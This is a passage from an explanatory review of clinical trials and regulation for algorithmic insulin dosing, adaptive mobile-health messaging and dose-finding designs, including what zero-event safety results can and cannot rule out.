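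The main safety measure was time below 54 mg/dL, and its median was 0.0% in both groups. This is weak evidence of safety. The trial's safety criterion allowed an increase of up to 2 percentage points, although the consensus goal is to spend less than 1% of the time below that level. The reported figures also show only that at least three quarters of patients had 0.0%, so up to 14 of the 59 patients in the AP-A group could have had dangerous lows without affecting those figures.

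### Weekly learning from one person's data

In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) tested a program that did learn during its trial. They gave 84 adults with type 1 diabetes a phone app that calculates insulin doses. For half of them, an algorithm at McGill University updated the app's settings every week for 12 weeks.

Each week, the algorithm fits a model of blood sugar to the person's latest data and estimates which settings would have worked best. It then recommends a mixture of these and the current settings. The mixture stays closer to the current settings if the model fits the data poorly or the estimate is uncertain. Another rule makes the recommendation less aggressive if blood sugar tends to run low after meals. The algorithm never tries a dose just to learn from it, so it is better described as repeated estimation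 than as reinforcement learning.

A member of the clinical team had to approve any change of more than 30% from the starting value or from the last approved one. The team reviewed 50 such changes and approved them all without modification. The rule does not cap the dose. A daily dose of 20 units could rise to 26 without approval. If someone then approved 26, the dose could rise to almost 34 before the next review.

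HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.40 points (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). By the last week, the algorithm had raised both background and mealtime insulin for 12 people, lowered both for 11, and raised one and lowered the other for 19. A general instruction to take more insulin could not have produced this pattern, which suggests that personalisation mattered.

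The glucose sensors, however, showed no difference between the groups in time within, above or below the target range. Kobayati and colleagues suspect that the sensors were inaccurate and the sample too small. This is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about the improvement. Both groups spent more than the recommended maximum of 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Neither had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

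The group with the algorithm reported 22 adverse events, and the other group reported 4. Respiratory infections, which an insulin algorithm is unlikely to have caused, accounted for 12 of the 22 events and 3 of the 4. Participants knew which version they had and reported many events themselves, so differences in reporting may explain part of the gap.

A smaller trial found a much larger effect. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes how 30 people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. Among those who used a continuous glucose monitor and received weekly advice from an algorithm, the time their blood sugar spent in the safe range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%. Among those who monitored their own blood sugar, it rose from 50.2% to 55.3%. Some of the extra gain may have come from the monitor rather than the algorithm. Novo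 Nordisk, which makes insulin, funded the trial.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, five of them in type 1 diabetes, from a search up to 24 July 2026. It found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or other serious events, but describes the trials as small and short. The search seems to have missed the McGill trial, since Canada is not among the countries the review lists.

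The review's categories include decision support, dose calculators and neural networks, but not reinforcement learning. A neural network does not necessarily learn to make better decisions. In one of the seven trials, six adults used a pump with a small network that its developers had trained to copy an existing controller's decisions. In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of that controller's. Reinforcement learning for insulin pumps is at an earlier stage. For example, *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a reinforcement learning controller that its developers evaluated on virtual patients.

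### Messages and treatments that adapt during a trial

Mobile-health trials use methods much closer to the contextual bandits in earlier sections. The HeartSteps app suggests short walks, and Oralytics sends messages that encourage people to brush their teeth. Both use versions of Thompson's method and keep updating while people use them. The context includes recent behaviour, and the action is to send a message or stay silent.

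Both programs keep the probability of sending a message between fixed bounds:

$$p_t=\min\{p_{\max},\,\max\{p_{\min},\,\hat p_t\}\},$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the probability that the learning algorithm proposes. The lower bound makes the program keep exploring, which also helps researchers measure the effect of messages afterwards. The upper bound limits how often it can bother people.

If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.8 and there are two chances a day to send a message, the expected number per week is between 2.8 and 11.2. But someone at the upper bound has about a 4% chance of getting all 14 messages in a given week. If 14 messages would make people delete the app, the developers also need a hard weekly maximum.

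*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports on REINFORCE, a trial of text messages for people with diabetes. A program learned which kinds of message each person responded to, and electronic pill bottles recorded adherence in the group that received messages and the group that did not. Adherence was higher with the messages, but the estimate was imprecise because the sample was small and people varied more than expected. The trial also did not compare personalised messages with ordinary ones, so the benefit may have come from receiving reminders at all rather than from personalisation.

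None of these programs can change a drug or a dose. People are safe mainly because the programs' actions have limited effects, so the developers have little need for a statistical guarantee about harm.

Some cancer trials learn online with more at stake. I-SPY2, the breast cancer trial that Scauda and colleagues reanalysed, uses tumour subtype as the context. It assigns drugs at random but favours those that have done well so far in patients with the same subtype. It does not, however, learn a dose for each patient.

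In early dose-finding trials, researchers learn about doses but usually ignore most differences between patients. They begin with a low dose, observe side effects in a few people and then decide whether the next group can have a higher dose. The protocol typically forbids skipping dose levels and requires researchers to stop the trial if too many patients have serious side effects.

Some of these designs also exclude any dose whose estimated probability of being too toxic is above a limit, such as 25%. This resembles the pessimism about cost in bandit algorithms, where the limit is usually a much stricter 5%. The estimate depends on the assumed dose-toxicity curve, so the simple rule against skipping doses remains useful.

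### Commercial automated insulin delivery

Commercial insulin pumps have more autonomy than any of the dosing programs above, although their controllers are simpler. A sensor measures blood sugar, software calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it without a doctor approving each dose.

Innolitics' *K243823* (2025) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's record for one such controller, Control-IQ+, which the agency cleared on 24 February 2025. The software raises, lowers or suspends background insulin according to sensor readings and predicted blood sugar. It can also give an extra dose if it predicts that blood sugar will exceed a set threshold.

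The software applies a fixed control rule to the person's blood sugar readings, recent insulin and personal settings. It is not reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try uncertain doses to discover a better rule. It protects the person by limiting insulin delivery and suspending it when necessary. Suspension cannot remove insulin that the body has already absorbed, so it has to begin before blood sugar gets too low.

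The FDA places these controllers in its middle risk class, with special requirements. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and test whether people can operate the device correctly. They must also show that treatment stays safe if the connection between the sensor, software and pump fails.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a 13-week randomised trial of the Control-IQ+ system in 319 people, two thirds of whom got the system. The others kept their usual insulin treatment and used a continuous glucose monitor. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with automated delivery and from 8.1% to 7.8% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). Time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with the system.

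U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes* reports that one person in the trial's automated insulin delivery group had severe hypoglycaemia. The manufacturer ran the trial at 21 centres in the United States and Canada. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) summarises a commentary warning that users still need to pay attention and solve problems with the technology.

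A newer trial tested the twiist system on 307 adults with type 2 diabetes, also for 13 weeks. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.4% and time in range rose from 57% to 73%. The trial had no control group. In the Control-IQ+ trial, HbA1c fell by 0.3 points among patients who did not use that system, so a substantial part of the 0.7-point improvement with twiist might have happened without it.

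Three other systems have clearance for type 2 diabetes. The next step is to automate mealtime insulin more fully. Mount Sinai's *Evaluation of the Fully Closed Loop Omnipod® System in Type 2 Diabetes* describes a 26-week randomised trial that began in April 2026 and is due to end in September 2027.

### Software that changes after approval

A regulator can review a program once if the program changes only its settings for each person and does so by a fixed rule. One example is AKL-T01, a video game that the FDA cleared as a treatment for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The game adjusts its difficulty to the child's performance (Rim, 2026, *SAFE_DTx*). The developer can test this rule before approval, even though no two children will play exactly the same game.

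Retraining the rule itself on new patients is harder to regulate, because the software then differs from what the regulator reviewed. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

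In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned modifications in such a plan, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer must also say whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every device will get the same update or each will adapt to local conditions.

For an insulin program, the plan might allow retraining every three months with the same inputs and the same maximum dose. Each new version would replace the old one only if it passed a test on recent records. This works much like a Seldonian algorithm, though the FDA does not require that algorithm's particular statistical guarantee. The test would have the usual weaknesses of evaluation on past records.

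A program that updates after every patient would be much harder to fit into such a plan, since nobody could test each new version separately. The manufacturer would need evidence that every possible version is acceptable. Fixed dose limits and a reliable fallback would make this easier, because they apply no matter what the program learns. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined and documented it at the first assessment.

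Rim writes that regulators and clinicians generally prefer human oversight to fully autonomous digital therapies. Automated insulin delivery is an important exception, probably because a doctor could not approve a dose every few minutes. Its controllers give insulin autonomously but do not rewrite their own rules without human oversight.

### What zero serious events can rule out

Several of the insulin trials had no severe hypoglycaemia, but they were too small to show that it is rare. Suppose each patient independently has a probability $p$ of a serious event during a trial. The probability of seeing none among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

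$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a trial of 100 patients records no serious harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3%. If a treatment seriously harmed 3 patients in 100, almost 5% of trials of this size would still record no serious harm.

The limits also depend on how long each trial lasted, so the last column below divides 3 by the total time patients spent in the trial. This assumes that events occur at a constant rate and that everyone stayed to the end. Some people left early, so the true limits are slightly higher.

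| Trial | People using the program | Duration | Highest compatible share of people harmed | Highest compatible rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Up to 5 days | 17% | 14 events |
| Ying and colleagues | 75 | 5 days | 3.9% | 2.9 events |
| Kobayati and colleagues | 42 | 12 weeks | 6.9% | 0.3 events |

The trial with 75 people sets a lower upper limit on the share of people harmed than the one with 42, but it provides much less evidence about long-term use because its participants spent a combined total of only about one year on the program. This trial alone could not exclude a rate of three severe episodes per person per year, although nobody expects a rate that high.

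The true rate of a harm is also uncertain when a trial records only one event. In the Control-IQ+ trial, about 213 people used automated insulin delivery, and one had severe hypoglycaemia. That is 0.5% over 13 weeks, but the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 2.2%.

A trial would need about 3,000 patients without an event to rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000. Comparing two treatments takes more patients. If usual care causes a serious event in 1% of patients, a trial needs roughly 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a program doubles the risk.

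No trial described here was close to that size. Manufacturers can collect more data after approval, when thousands of people use a device. But if an update changes how the program chooses doses, 3,000 uneventful courses of treatment under the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.
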